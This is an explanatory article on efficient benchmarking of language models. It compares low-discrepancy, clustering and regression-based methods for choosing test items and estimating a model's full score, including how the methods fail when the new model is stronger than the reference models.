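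Cordero Encinar and colleagues got a similar result when they applied the bell curve to the logarithm of the odds of success. This logarithm can take any value, while the chance of success stays between 0 and 1. On GPQA, this version was slower and less accurate than the simple one. This was true for both pass-fail and graded scores, whether the method chose the items or drew them at random.

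## Can tasks be chosen to cover the space evenly instead of at random?

Bayesian quadrature tends to spread its subset over the pool, because an item that resembles one already run adds little information. *Low-discrepancy designs* are built specifically to spread points evenly. They come from quasi-Monte Carlo, a branch of numerical analysis that estimates the average of a function over a cube from a limited number of points. Each axis of the cube represents one setting of the problem, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

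### Star discrepancy and the error bound

The *star discrepancy*, D*, measures how unevenly a set of points covers a cube. Each box with one corner at the cube's origin contains some share of the points, and D* is the largest difference between that share and the box's volume. On a line from 0 to 1, the boxes are intervals that start at 0. Four points at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 have a star discrepancy of 0.125, the lowest possible for four points. Points at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, which a random draw might produce, have a star discrepancy of 0.45, because three quarters of them lie in the first 30 percent of the line.

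The *Koksma–Hlawka inequality* turns evenness into a limit on the error. Clèment, Doerr and Paquete (2021), in *Star Discrepancy Subset Selection*, give it in this form:

|average of f over the points − true average of f| ≤ V(f) × D*

V(f) is the *variation* of the function. With one setting, it is the sum of all the function's rises and falls. A score that drops steadily from 1 to 0 as a task gets harder has a variation of 1, so 100 evenly spaced tests give its average to within half a percentage point. The average of 100 randomly chosen tests has a standard error of 2.9 points. With several settings, the variation also includes how much the effect of one setting depends on the others.

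### How Halton and Sobol points fill a cube

John Halton and Ilya Sobol devised the two best-known constructions in the 1960s. To build a Halton sequence, write the counting numbers in a prime base, reverse the digits and put them after the point. In base 2, the number 6 is 110, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. Each axis has its own prime:

| Number | In base 2 | First coordinate | In base 3 | Second coordinate |
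|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 11 | 3/4 | 10 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 100 | 1/8 | 11 | 4/9 |
| 5 | 101 | 5/8 | 12 | 7/9 |
| 6 | 110 | 3/8 | 20 | 2/9 |

New points fall in the gaps between earlier ones, so an evaluator can stop after any number of tests. But with large primes, the early points can cover the space unevenly. A design with ten settings uses the primes 23 and 29 for its last two axes, and on those axes its first 22 points are (1/23, 1/29), (2/23, 2/29) and so on, all on one straight line. An evaluator who ran only 22 tests would never test a high value of one setting together with a low value of the other.

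Sobol sequences use base 2 on every axis and combine the binary digits in a different fixed pattern for each axis. In two dimensions, each of the first 16 points falls in its own box whether you cut the square into 4 by 4, 2 by 8 or 1 by 16 boxes. In more dimensions, this guarantee is weaker. Such sequences are most even at particular sizes, such as powers of 2 (Van Huffel, Kirk and colleagues, *Neural Low-Discrepancy Sequences*, 2026). So 64 or 128 tests may be a better choice than 100.

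*Latin hypercube sampling*, a simpler method, cuts each axis into n equal slices and places n points so that every slice contains exactly one. This spreads the points well along each axis, but an unlucky draw can still put them all near the cube's diagonal.

### Why the theory promises little for 100 tests

The error of a random sample of size n shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, however many settings there are. For a low-discrepancy sequence, the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to (ln n)^d/n, where d is the number of settings. The second expression is smaller once n is large enough, but with several settings n must be very large. The table omits the constants that multiply these expressions.

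| Settings (d) | (ln n)^d/n at n = 100 | At n = 10,000 | Falls below 1/√n for good at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.0009 | always below |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.0085 | n ≈ 5,500 |
| 5 | 21 | 6.6 | n ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 43,000 | 440,000 | n ≈ 10³⁹ |
| Random sample, 1/√n | 0.1 | 0.01 | |

With ten settings, the expression grows until n reaches about 22,000. For 20 settings, *Computational Investigation of Low-Discrepancy Sequences in Simulation Algorithms for Bayesian Networks* (Cheng and Druzdzel, 2000) puts the crossover at around 10⁷⁵ points, apparently using base-10 logarithms.

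A star discrepancy can never exceed 1, so a limit of 43,000 gives no information about how evenly the points are spread. In practice they are spread much more evenly than the formula suggests. Bossek, Kerschke and colleagues measured the star discrepancy of 125 points in four dimensions in *One-Shot Decision-Making with and without Surrogates* (2019). It was about 0.08 for a Halton sequence and 0.16 for random points, while the formula gives a limit of 4.3.

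More even points do not always give better results. Bossek and colleagues used their designs to find the lowest value of 24 standard test functions and to approximate the functions. The low-discrepancy designs did better than random points, but the correlation between discrepancy and performance was weak. For approximation, designs they evolved for particular functions did significantly better, even though these were nearly as uneven as random points.

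### When even designs help anyway

Low-discrepancy designs help most when the function is smooth and only a few settings matter much. If two of ten settings determine nearly all of a model's score, the points only need to cover those two evenly, and the problem behaves almost as if it had two dimensions. This may explain why the designs often do better than theory predicts. Cheng and Druzdzel tested them on networks of 5 to 179 linked uncertain variables and found that Sobol points in particular gave significantly more accurate estimates than random ones.

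Pass-fail scores are not smooth. For example, a model might pass a task with two difficulty settings, each from 0 to 1, whenever the settings add up to less than 1. Calculating the variation involves dividing the square of possible settings into a fine grid. For each cell, the scores at two opposite corners are added and those at the other two subtracted, and the results are then summed, ignoring their signs. Each cell along the slanting border between passes and failures gives 1 or −1. A finer grid has more of these cells, so the variation is infinite and the Koksma–Hlawka inequality puts no limit on the error. Evenly spread points may still beat random ones here, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

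### How randomising restores an error estimate

A fixed design gives one average with no estimate of its error, and the usual standard error formula does not apply because the points depend on each other. The remedy is to add the same random amount to every point's value on an axis, subtracting 1 from any result above 1. The points stay evenly spaced, but each one individually is now equally likely to be anywhere, which makes the average unbiased, as Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *QuasiMoTTo*.

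To estimate the error, the evaluator repeats the design with several independent shifts. For example, 100 tests could be five shifted sets of 20. The standard deviation of the five averages, divided by √5, is the standard error of their overall mean. However, sets of 20 cover the space less evenly than a single set of 100, and five averages give only a rough standard error. Instead of shifts, the evaluator can use Owen scrambling, which randomly permutes the digits of the coordinates.

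*QuasiMoTTo* uses shifted points to vary a language model's repeated attempts at one problem. A model uses a random number to pick each piece of its answer, and the method replaces independent random numbers with evenly spread ones so that the attempts differ more. On four kinds of puzzle, small models needed 25 to 47 percent fewer attempts for the same chance of at least one success. The method reduces the number of attempts needed per task but not the number of tasks, and it requires control over the model's random numbers.

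### A benchmark is a list of texts

An evaluator usually can't find a test at a chosen point in a cube, such as (3/8, 2/9), because the pool is a finite list of questions and their text doesn't determine where in the cube they belong. Even if each question had coordinates, the questions would not fill the cube evenly, and the pool average counts every question equally wherever it lies.

To estimate the pool average, a subset has to match the pool's distribution, or the evaluator has to weight the results. Suppose 800 of 1,000 items are routine and close together, and the target passes 85 percent of them. The other 200 are unusual and widely scattered, and it passes 10 percent of those. The pool average is 70 percent. A subset that covers the space evenly might take half its items from each group, and its average would be 47.5 percent.

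Covering the space evenly is easy when it has a single coordinate, such as the number of reference models that solve each item. In *systematic sampling*, we sort the items by that number, pick a random starting point among the first ten, and take every tenth item from there. The subset is then spread almost perfectly evenly across the pool. Each item still has a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the subset's average is an unbiased estimate of the pool's average. On pass-fail items, systematic sampling should reduce the standard error about as much as the stratified sample in the earlier example, which reduced it from 4.35 points to about 3.5.

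Choosing evenly spread tasks gets much harder with more coordinates. Clément and colleagues studied how to pick the subset of a given set of points with the lowest star discrepancy. They proved the problem NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their two exact methods worked in two and three dimensions, and got much slower beyond about 140 points. An embedding model typically gives each question hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

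### Kernel discrepancy and its link to Bayesian quadrature

*Kernel discrepancy*, also known as maximum mean discrepancy, needs no cube. It only requires a number k_ij for how similar items i and j are, such as the covariance in a Gaussian process. Kirk (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Low-Discrepancy Subset Selection*, gives a version that compares a subset with a finite pool. In words, its square is

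(average k within the subset) − 2 × (average k between subset and pool) + (average k within the pool)

where each average covers all pairs, including every item with itself. It is small when the chosen items resemble the pool as a whole but not each other. Van Huffel and colleagues give the matching error bound, in which kernel discrepancy replaces D* and a different measure of the function's variation replaces V(f).

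The link to Bayesian quadrature follows from the rule for the variance of a difference. If k is the covariance of the target's scores, the first term is the variance of the subset average, the middle term is twice the covariance of the subset and pool averages, and the last term is the variance of the pool average. The squared kernel discrepancy is then the variance of the difference between the two averages. If all items also have the same prior mean, it equals the mean squared error that the Gaussian process predicts for a plain average of the subset. Bayesian quadrature replaces the equal weights with the weights that minimize this error.

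The four-item pool from the discussion of Bayesian quadrature shows the difference. Items 1 and 2 are closely related, and item 3 belongs to the other pair.

| Items run | Squared kernel discrepancy (plain average) | Variance with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.070 | 0.043 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The plain average is nearly as good as the best weighting when the items are well spread. The weights matter more when the items are badly spread, because Bayesian quadrature gives less weight to the scores from the two similar items and keeps its estimate closer to the prior mean.

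ProEval can therefore be seen as choosing items step by step to make the kernel discrepancy small, with the best weights. How well this works depends on the kernel k. For example, ProEval's errors were larger with text embeddings.

Kirk proves that choosing the best subset is again NP-hard, and Kirk's search method has been tested only in two dimensions. Adding one item at a time is practical for large pools. *ICLHerd* (2026) does this to select training data for language models. Apart from Bayesian quadrature, few, if any, published trials seem to use star or kernel discrepancy to choose a language model's test tasks.

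### Even coverage of an embedding space

Direct trials of simpler ways to spread a subset over text embeddings have produced conflicting results. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that links any two questions whose embeddings are closer than a threshold, then looks for the largest set of questions with no links between them. The paper compares its recommended version with 1,000 random subsets of the same size, using the scores of 66 models. The errors are averages in points.

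| Benchmark (items run) | Even coverage | Random subset |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, science (116 of 446) | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval, following instructions (200 of 541) | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, academic knowledge (284 of 1,000) | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH, competition mathematics (332 of 1,000) | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Even coverage ranked the models almost as well as random subsets did, but its error in the scores was 1.6 to 3 times as large. As in the example of routine and unusual items, the cause is that even coverage changes the proportions of different kinds of questions. On MMLU-Pro, a very similar subset cut the share of mathematics questions from 12.5 to 6.4 percent and doubled the share of biology questions. Such changes alter the mix of difficulty and shift many models' scores in the same direction.

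Weighting could correct the mix, but embeddings would still help little. Kjorvezir and colleagues paired each question left out with its nearest neighbour in the subset and compared how many models solved each. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.21, so the neighbour's difficulty explains at most about 4 percent of the variation in the question's difficulty. Pairing questions at random within a category gave a correlation of around 0.1.

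Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, got the opposite result. They pooled 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks and chose between 70 and 200 of them by *facility location*, which looks for the subset that maximises the total similarity between every prompt in the pool and its closest chosen prompt. With 80 prompts, the average error was 5.0 percent of a model's true score, compared with 8.4 percent for random prompts. With 200, it was 5.3 percent compared with 7.9. Another method, *k-center*, repeatedly adds the prompt farthest from all those chosen so far, so it favours unusual prompts. Using the same embeddings, its error was 13.9 percent with 80 prompts and 10.6 percent with 200, both worse than random.

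The two studies may disagree because they estimate different things. Yao and colleagues estimate an average in which all 35 benchmarks count equally, although MMLU-Pro alone supplies a fifth of the prompts. A random draw of 80 prompts therefore takes about 16 from MMLU-Pro and misses many small benchmarks. In their usual setup, facility location sets the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, which pushes it to cover every benchmark. It still beat random prompts without this setting, perhaps because prompts from the same benchmark tend to be similar anyway. But a random sample of two or three prompts from each benchmark would also cover them all, and Yao and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison. The method also relies slightly on reference scores, since they used the scores of 12 models to tune one of its parameters.

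### Clustering by reference scores or rated demands

If the text of items does little to predict which ones a model will pass, earlier models' results may predict it better. *Anchor Points* (Vivek et al., 2024) represents each item by a list of reference models' scores on it and clusters items whose lists are highly correlated. As in *tinyBenchmarks*, the evaluator then runs one central item per cluster and weights it by the cluster's size, so that crowded regions are not underweighted.

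The weights can make the estimate less precise. If one of ten clusters holds half the pool and the other nine share the rest equally, a single answer decides half of the estimate. If scores within a cluster vary as much as scores in the whole pool, the ten items are only as precise as 3.6 random ones. Clustering helps only if the target gets the same result on items in the same cluster, which is less likely when there are few reference models. Yao and colleagues fitted item descriptions to the scores of different groups of 12 models, and on one benchmark the similarities between items derived from one group had a correlation of only 0.30 with those derived from another.

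*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) needs no reference scores because it selects items by what they require. GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social sciences. The method compresses the 16 ratings into three coordinates, clusters the items and tests the target on the item nearest each cluster's centre. It then combines two estimates, one from the results weighted by cluster size and one from curves that predict the target's success from each rating.

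They tested this on the 28,659 questions in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks. The random sample drew from each benchmark in proportion to its size.

| Share of items run | *Scales++* (error in points) | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (about 72) | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5% | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The gain at the smallest sample size is equivalent to adding about 50 random questions per model. Rating the pool took 16 GPT-4o calls per question, or nearly 460,000 in all. If a call costs as much as a test question, it would take thousands of evaluations to recover that expense. Bean and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the ratings, which can process the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes. With the predicted ratings, the error was 3.6 points when using 0.25 percent of the questions, and slightly higher than with random sampling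 when using 1 or 2 percent.

Results were better on Humanity's Last Exam, for which no public item-level scores were available. With 1 percent of the questions and six recent models, the error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for randomly chosen questions. Clustering alone gave an error of 4.2 points, so part of the gain came from the prediction curves. With 2 percent of the questions, the advantage over random choice shrank to 0.3 points, and clustering alone did slightly worse than random choice.

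### Tests generated from settings

Low-discrepancy designs are easy to use when a program generates the tests from a few settings, because every point in the cube then corresponds to a real test. In an early example from driving, *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) tested image classifiers on pictures of a road with a car on it, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. Using 1,000 points from a lattice, another low-discrepancy design, it found that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. It also found an isolated Inception-v3 failure surrounded by correct answers.

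In a second test, a simulated car had to brake for cows. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, choosing the values with a Halton sequence and with an ordinary grid. A grid of 1,000 tests tries only ten values of each of the three settings, while a Halton sequence of the same length tries 1,000 values of each. The researchers found a cluster of missed cows, and most of the misclassified images led to a collision in the simulator. But they did not compare either design with random points, and they were looking for failures, not estimating a failure rate.

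Researchers now use similar designs to test language models and agents. *One Size Fits None* (2026) uses Latin hypercube sampling to invent clients with different ages, incomes and savings, then asks language models for investment advice. The correlations between these three characteristics are below 0.07, so a regression can separate the influence of each. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses the same sampling method to vary the environments of autonomous agents. Both papers use the design to cover many conditions, so they provide no evidence of how accurately it estimates an average score.

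Settings such as the language of a prompt or the tools an agent may use have no natural order, so their options can't be spaced evenly, but tests can still be balanced across them. Five settings with four options each have 1,024 combinations, yet a suitable set of 16 tests includes every pair of options from any two settings exactly once. Most combinations of three or more options remain untested.

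An even design also weights every value of a setting equally, which may not match real use. If most users write short prompts, the evaluator can rank real prompts by length and space the points evenly along that ranking, so that common lengths come up more often.

Randomness in the model's answers limits the gain even in this favourable case. Suppose the model's chance of success falls steadily from 100 percent to zero as one setting changes. With 100 random tests, the standard error of the average is 5.0 percentage points. Spacing the tests evenly removes the error from drawing too many easy or hard tests, but each test is still a single pass or fail, so the standard error only falls to 4.1 points.

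## Do structured methods beat random sampling when the new model resembles earlier ones?

Regression, item response theory and Bayesian quadrature all assume that the target's results follow patterns in the reference models' results. This assumption is most plausible in *interpolation*, when the target's performance falls within the range of the reference models' performance. Four studies have compared several methods in this setting. The table gives each study's best method and how much lower its error was than that of the random-sample mean.

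| Study | Reference models | Items run | Best method | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 63 or more | 50 | Regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets | 42% |
| Bowyer and colleagues | 30 | 10% of the pool | mRMR with kernel ridge regression | 45% |
| Cordero Encinar and colleagues, pass-fail scores | about 46 to 219 | every subset size | BayesAME | 20 to 37% |
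| Cordero Encinar and colleagues, graded scores | about 17 to 139 | every subset size | BayesAME | 32 to 63% |
| Ling and colleagues | 5 | 2 to 50% of the pool | BestRand | 11 to 16% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the studies use different benchmarks and measures of error. Still, a structured method beat the plain average in all four studies. But the best method varied between studies, and some methods that did well in one did worse than the plain average in another.

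### Fifty items and dozens of reference models

For each of 19 benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues used a random three quarters of the available models as reference models and the rest as targets. Every target ran on 50 items. All ten alternatives to the random-sample mean had lower errors on more than half of the benchmarks, and nine of them cut the average error by more than 20 percent.

The best of the older methods, gp-IRT, achieved a cut of 30 percent. Ridge regression on a random subset achieved 37 percent. The best method overall achieved 42 percent. It involved drawing 10,000 random subsets, fitting a regression to each, and keeping the subset whose regression best predicted reference models left out of the fitting.

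For a model that succeeds on 70 percent of a large pool, a random sample of 50 items has an MAE of about 5.2 points. Cuts of this size would lower the error to 3.6 points with gp-IRT, 3.3 with regression and 3.0 with the search. A plain average would need about 100, 130 and 150 random items, respectively, to match these errors.

gp-IRT picks its items by clustering, while the regression takes whatever items it is given and still does better. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from learning to predict the full score, and that the choice of items plays a fairly minor role.

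Bowyer and colleagues then improved both steps. They took pass-fail results on 13 benchmarks and picked 15, 30 or 50 reference models, spread over the range of scores. The table shows their results on seven of the benchmarks, with 30 reference models and a tenth of the items. Kendall's τ measures how well each method ranked the targets.

| Items | Estimate | RMSE (points) | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
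| mRMR | Kernel ridge regression | 1.93 | 0.84 |
| mRMR | Ridge regression | 2.22 | 0.82 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Kernel ridge regression | 2.31 | 0.80 |
| Clustered | gp-IRT | 2.35 | 0.80 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Ridge regression | 2.48 | 0.78 |
| Random | AIPW | 3.02 | 0.77 |
| Random | Plain average | 3.54 | 0.77 |
| Clustered (*Anchor Points*) | Average weighted by cluster size | 4.88 | 0.74 |

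The error depends on both how the items are selected and which regression is used. Replacing the search with mRMR lowers the error by 10 percent under ordinary ridge regression and by 16 percent under kernel ridge regression. Switching from ordinary to kernel ridge regression lowers it by 7 percent for the searched subsets and 13 percent for the mRMR subsets. A plain average would need about 27 percent of the items to match what mRMR with kernel ridge regression achieves with 10 percent.

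With 15 reference models, which is too few for mRMR, gp-IRT had the lowest errors. Its clusters cover the whole range of difficulty, so the subset it selects is roughly representative even when the fitted curves are poor.

*Anchor Points*, at the bottom of the table, did worse than random sampling, though its subsets still had some use. When Bowyer and colleagues kept its items but replaced the weighted average with a regression, its predictions improved, and on some coding benchmarks it became the best method.

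### How BestRand works with five models

Thirty models with complete results are more than many evaluators have, especially for a new or private benchmark. Ling and colleagues designed BestRand for about five, which they call *probes*. To choose n items, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random shortlist of 4n items, or take the whole pool if it is smaller than that, and run the five probes on it.
2. Calculate each probe's average score on the shortlist.
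3. Draw 128 random subsets of n items from the shortlist, and calculate each probe's average score on each subset.
4. Keep the subset whose five averages are closest to the shortlist averages, measured by the sum of the squared differences.

Every target then runs on that subset, and the estimate is its plain average score.

Suppose the five probes average 40, 55, 60, 70 and 85 percent on the shortlist. On one candidate subset they average 42, 54, 61, 69 and 86 percent, so the sum of squared differences is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. On another they average 46, 60, 66, 75 and 88 percent, for a sum of 131. BestRand ranks the first subset higher because its sum is smaller. The second is too easy for all five probes, and probably for the target as well. Matching the probes' averages can only remove sampling error that the target shares with the probes.

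The search over 128 subsets is simple arithmetic, so most of the compute goes to running the probes. With 1,000 items in the pool and a subset of 100, running five probes on a shortlist of 400 items takes 2,000 runs. On the text benchmarks, BestRand's error with a tenth of the items was 2.67 points, compared with 3.17 for a random subset. A random sample would need about 135 items to match it, so BestRand saves about 35 runs per target. If a probe run takes as much compute as a target run, BestRand needs nearly 60 targets to save as much compute as the probes use. If the probes' scores are already public, it saves compute from the first target.

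Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks, each with five reference models and 5 to 20 other models as targets. The table gives the MAE in points on the 44 text benchmarks. *ZipBench* is a recent method that creates artificial models by majority vote among the real ones, adds them to the score matrix, and then fits IRT curves.

| Method | 2% of items | 10% | 50% | Average over six sizes |
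|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 0.85 | 2.92 |
| *ZipBench* | 6.48 | 3.03 | 1.10 | 3.23 |
| Random subset, plain average | 7.37 | 3.17 | 1.05 | 3.47 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* | 7.45 | 3.26 | 1.45 | 3.65 |
| *Anchor Points* | 7.68 | 6.78 | 4.72 | 6.52 |

BestRand also had the lowest average error on 16 benchmarks with images (2.87 points, compared with 3.24 for random subsets) and on ten agent benchmarks (5.43, compared with 6.14).

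These gains are modest. A 16 percent cut in error is slightly smaller than the cut from stratified sampling in the earlier example, where the evaluator sorted items by how many reference models solved them. The two methods use much the same information.

The poor result for *tinyBenchmarks* is due more to the small number of reference models than to item response theory. The version tested estimates ten abilities, so it has to fit eleven parameters for each item from only five scores. Even so, it came surprisingly close to random sampling. Methods that fit a direct prediction formula to the five models did far worse. The two versions of one such method, *SparseEval*, had average errors of 12 and 21 points on text.

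Fitted methods improved when Ling and colleagues supplied more reference models, up to 1,000 on 12 of the benchmarks, and BestRand then roughly matched the strongest fitted method. The study did not test the methods that did best elsewhere (AIPW, mRMR and ridge regression on a random subset), so we don't know how BestRand compares with them. BestRand may well be the best choice with five reference models, but the case for it is weaker with 50.

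### Why a winner at 50 items can lose at 500

The size of the subset explains another disagreement. In Zhang and colleagues' study, ridge regression on a random subset cut the error by 37 percent. Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested a Bayesian version of this method on six pass-fail benchmarks, with half of the available models as references. It was about as accurate as the plain average on two benchmarks and worse on four, with more than twice the error on MMLU-Pro.

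Much of this is due to their measure of error. They calculated the RMSE at every subset size, multiplied it by the size, and added up the results. The error of a random-sample mean is proportional to √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of the pool that the target has run. Multiplying by f gives √(f(1 − f)), which is the same at 10 percent of the pool as at 90 percent. Half of the plain average's total therefore comes from subsets that contain more than half of the pool.

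At those sizes the plain average is hard to beat, because its error falls to zero once the target has run every item. Regression from the subset to the full score can still be wrong at that point, because its coefficients are fitted to the reference models, and a few dozen models are too few for the fit to weight every item equally. ProEval has the same weakness, and on this measure it did worse than the plain average on five of the six pass-fail benchmarks.

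*Anchor Points* shows the same effect in Ling and colleagues' results. Its error is close to that of a random subset when both use 2 percent of the items, but more than four times as large when both use 50 percent. This happens because the bias from its cluster weights hardly shrinks as the subset grows.

AIPW shows the opposite pattern. It did much worse than the regressions when Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods with a tenth of the items, but it was among the best methods in Cordero Encinar and colleagues' comparison, since its estimate does approach the true average as the subset grows.

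The appropriate measure depends on the evaluator. BayesAME can stop automatically, so its estimates need to be accurate at any subset size where it might stop. An evaluator who can run only 50 items should give little weight to results that include subsets as large as half the pool.

### Graded scores and other metrics

BayesAME's advantage over the plain average was larger with graded scores than with pass-fail scores. On the five benchmarks with both kinds of score, its error was 20 to 37 percent lower than the plain average's with pass-fail scores and 32 to 63 percent lower with graded ones. Graded scores can distinguish items that the same models pass, so they show in much more detail how items are related.

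mRMR, by contrast, lost its consistent advantage over the best of 10,000 random subsets when the scores were graded. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that better estimates of mutual information might help, since these are difficult to calculate from a few dozen graded scores. So it matters what kind of grade is available and how the method uses it.

A subset can also work well for one metric but poorly for another. Bowyer and colleagues chose coding problems using each reference model's success rate on a single attempt, then used the same problems to predict the chance of at least one success in up to 64 attempts. mRMR tends to select problems of medium difficulty, but a problem that is moderately hard to solve in one attempt can be easy to solve in 64. When subsets contained 10 or 15 percent of the problems, the more varied ones from *Anchor Points*, combined with regression, gave the best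 predictions.

Ling and colleagues found something similar on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated driving routes. When they chose half of the routes to match the probes' success rates, the error in the success rate was 1.9 points, compared with 2.3 for random routes. But the relative error in driving efficiency, another of the benchmark's four metrics, rose from 2.7 to 3.1 percent. Matching on all four metrics at once lowered the efficiency error to 1.7 percent and kept the success-rate error at about 1.9 points. An evaluator who reports several metrics should therefore match on all of them.

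### Better scores do not always mean better rankings

In Bowyer and colleagues' table, AIPW's error is 15 percent lower than the plain average's, but both have a τ of 0.77. This is probably because much of what AIPW corrects is a shift that affects every target, so the correction improves the scores without changing their order.

Even the best method improved the ranking only slightly. It raised τ from 0.77 to 0.84, which means that the share of model pairs in the right order rose from 88 or 89 percent to 92 percent. It also reduced the error in the scores by 45 percent. *Anchor Points* had a 38 percent larger error than random sampling but still put 87 percent of pairs in the right order.

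The method that estimates scores best may not rank models best. With very few reference models, gp-IRT had the lowest errors but ranked models less well because its estimates varied a lot between runs. A study that reports only rank correlations can make a method with badly wrong scores look good, and someone who only wants to rank models has less reason to use a complicated estimator.

### Choosing items or predicting scores?

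Cordero Encinar and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues more than they suggest. They present their results as a reply to Zhang and colleagues' paper and write that their analysis "overturns recent claims in the literature" by showing that choosing items does improve the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues did find a benefit from choosing items. Searching 10,000 subsets lowered the regression's error by a further 8 percent, which they considered small next to the 37 percent reduction from the regression itself. BayesAME's choice of items had a similar effect, lowering its error by 7 to 13 percent on pass-fail benchmarks, but its paper describes this as an advantage.

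BayesAME also tested its prediction method on random items, so its results separate the improvement due to the prediction method from the improvement due to choosing items. For each benchmark, the table sets the error of a plain average of random items to 100. The table includes every within-range test that used half of the reference models and allowed BayesAME to choose its own items.

| Benchmark | Scores | Random items, BayesAME prediction | Chosen items, BayesAME prediction |
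|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Pass-fail | 87 | 80 |
| BBH | Pass-fail | 72 | 63 |
| IFEval | Pass-fail | 77 | 68 |
| GPQA | Graded | 76 | 68 |
| MMLU-Pro | Graded | 62 | 47 |
| BBH | Graded | 50 | 37 |
| ARC-Challenge | Graded | 56 | 55 |
| MuSR | Graded | 66 | 55 |
| Natural Questions | Graded | 65 | 62 |

Prediction accounts for at least two thirds of the improvement on every benchmark, and for nearly all of it on ARC-Challenge. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that prediction matters more than choosing items. But choosing items also helps. On graded MMLU-Pro and BBH, it removes about a quarter of the error that remains after prediction.

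On the other three pass-fail benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge and MuSR, BayesAME defaulted to random items. Its error was still 25 to 35 percent lower than that of the plain average, entirely because of prediction. The Bayesian version of AIPW, which Zhang and colleagues had introduced for this purpose, came within 3 percent of BayesAME on all three. Choosing items therefore helps only where the reference models distinguish the items finely enough, a condition that Cordero Encinar and colleagues state themselves.

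A good argument for structured methods is that picking the best of 10,000 random subsets is a weak test of what selection can do. A pool of 1,000 items has about 10⁸⁵ possible subsets of 50, and 10,000 random draws are unlikely to include one that differs much from an ordinary random subset. mRMR, which builds its subset deliberately, beat this random search by 10 to 16 percent with the same type of regression. Zhang and colleagues' 8 percent is therefore better read as the gain from one simple way of choosing items than as the most that any method could gain.

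If choosing items lowers the error by 7 to 13 percent, it helps about as much as running 16 to 32 percent more random items. That saving is useful when each task costs several dollars and the score matrix already exists. But the evaluator can no longer fall back on the plain average if the prediction method is wrong for the target.

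## What happens when the new model is stronger than, or unlike, the earlier ones?

Evaluators often want a quick estimate for a model unlike any earlier one, such as a new release that may outperform them all. This is *extrapolation*, because the target's performance lies outside the reference models' range. Most structured methods then do much worse than a random sample of the same size.

### Items that no earlier model solved

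Suppose a pool of 1,000 items has 500 easy, 300 medium and 200 hard ones. The reference models average 50 percent on the pool, and none has solved a hard item. A new model solves 95 percent of the easy items, 90 percent of the medium ones and 60 percent of the hard ones, so its true score is 86.5 percent.

A random subset of 100 items contains about 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard ones. If the new model solves its usual share of each, the random-sample mean is 86.5 percent, but a regression from subset scores to full scores gives an estimate of 74.5 percent. Each hard item is a column of zeros in the score matrix, so it can't explain any differences among the reference models' scores, and the ridge penalty sets its coefficient to zero. At best, the formula adds one point for every easy or medium item solved, and it adds nothing for the new model's 12 successes on hard items.

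The penalty also shrinks the other coefficients, which pulls estimates towards the reference average. If it shrinks differences from that average by a fifth, the estimate drops from 74.5 to 69.6 percent. The same shrinkage would barely change the estimate for a model that scores near 50 percent.

Other methods have similar problems. ProEval gives each hard item a prior mean and variance of zero, so it predicts failure even on hard items that the target has just solved. In item response theory, any sufficiently high difficulty fits an item that every earlier model failed, so a strong model's predicted chance of solving it depends mostly on the prior assumptions used in calibration.

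AIPW avoids most of the bias because it fits its predictions to the new model's own answers and corrects them using a random sample. But it can't predict which hard items the new model will solve. Even predicting the right success rate for each of the three groups removes only 15 percent of the variance, which lowers the standard error by 8 percent.

### Tests with stronger targets

Zhang and colleagues simulated this situation on each of their 19 benchmarks by using the lowest-scoring half of the models as references and the top 30 percent as targets. The table gives the MAE in points.

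| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| *Anchor Points* | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Ridge regression, random subset | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Ridge regression, best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |

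When the target models were stronger than the earlier ones, the method that did best on similar targets did worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks. Quadrupling the number of items more than halved the plain average's error but lowered the regressions' errors by less than a fifth, because most of their error is bias.

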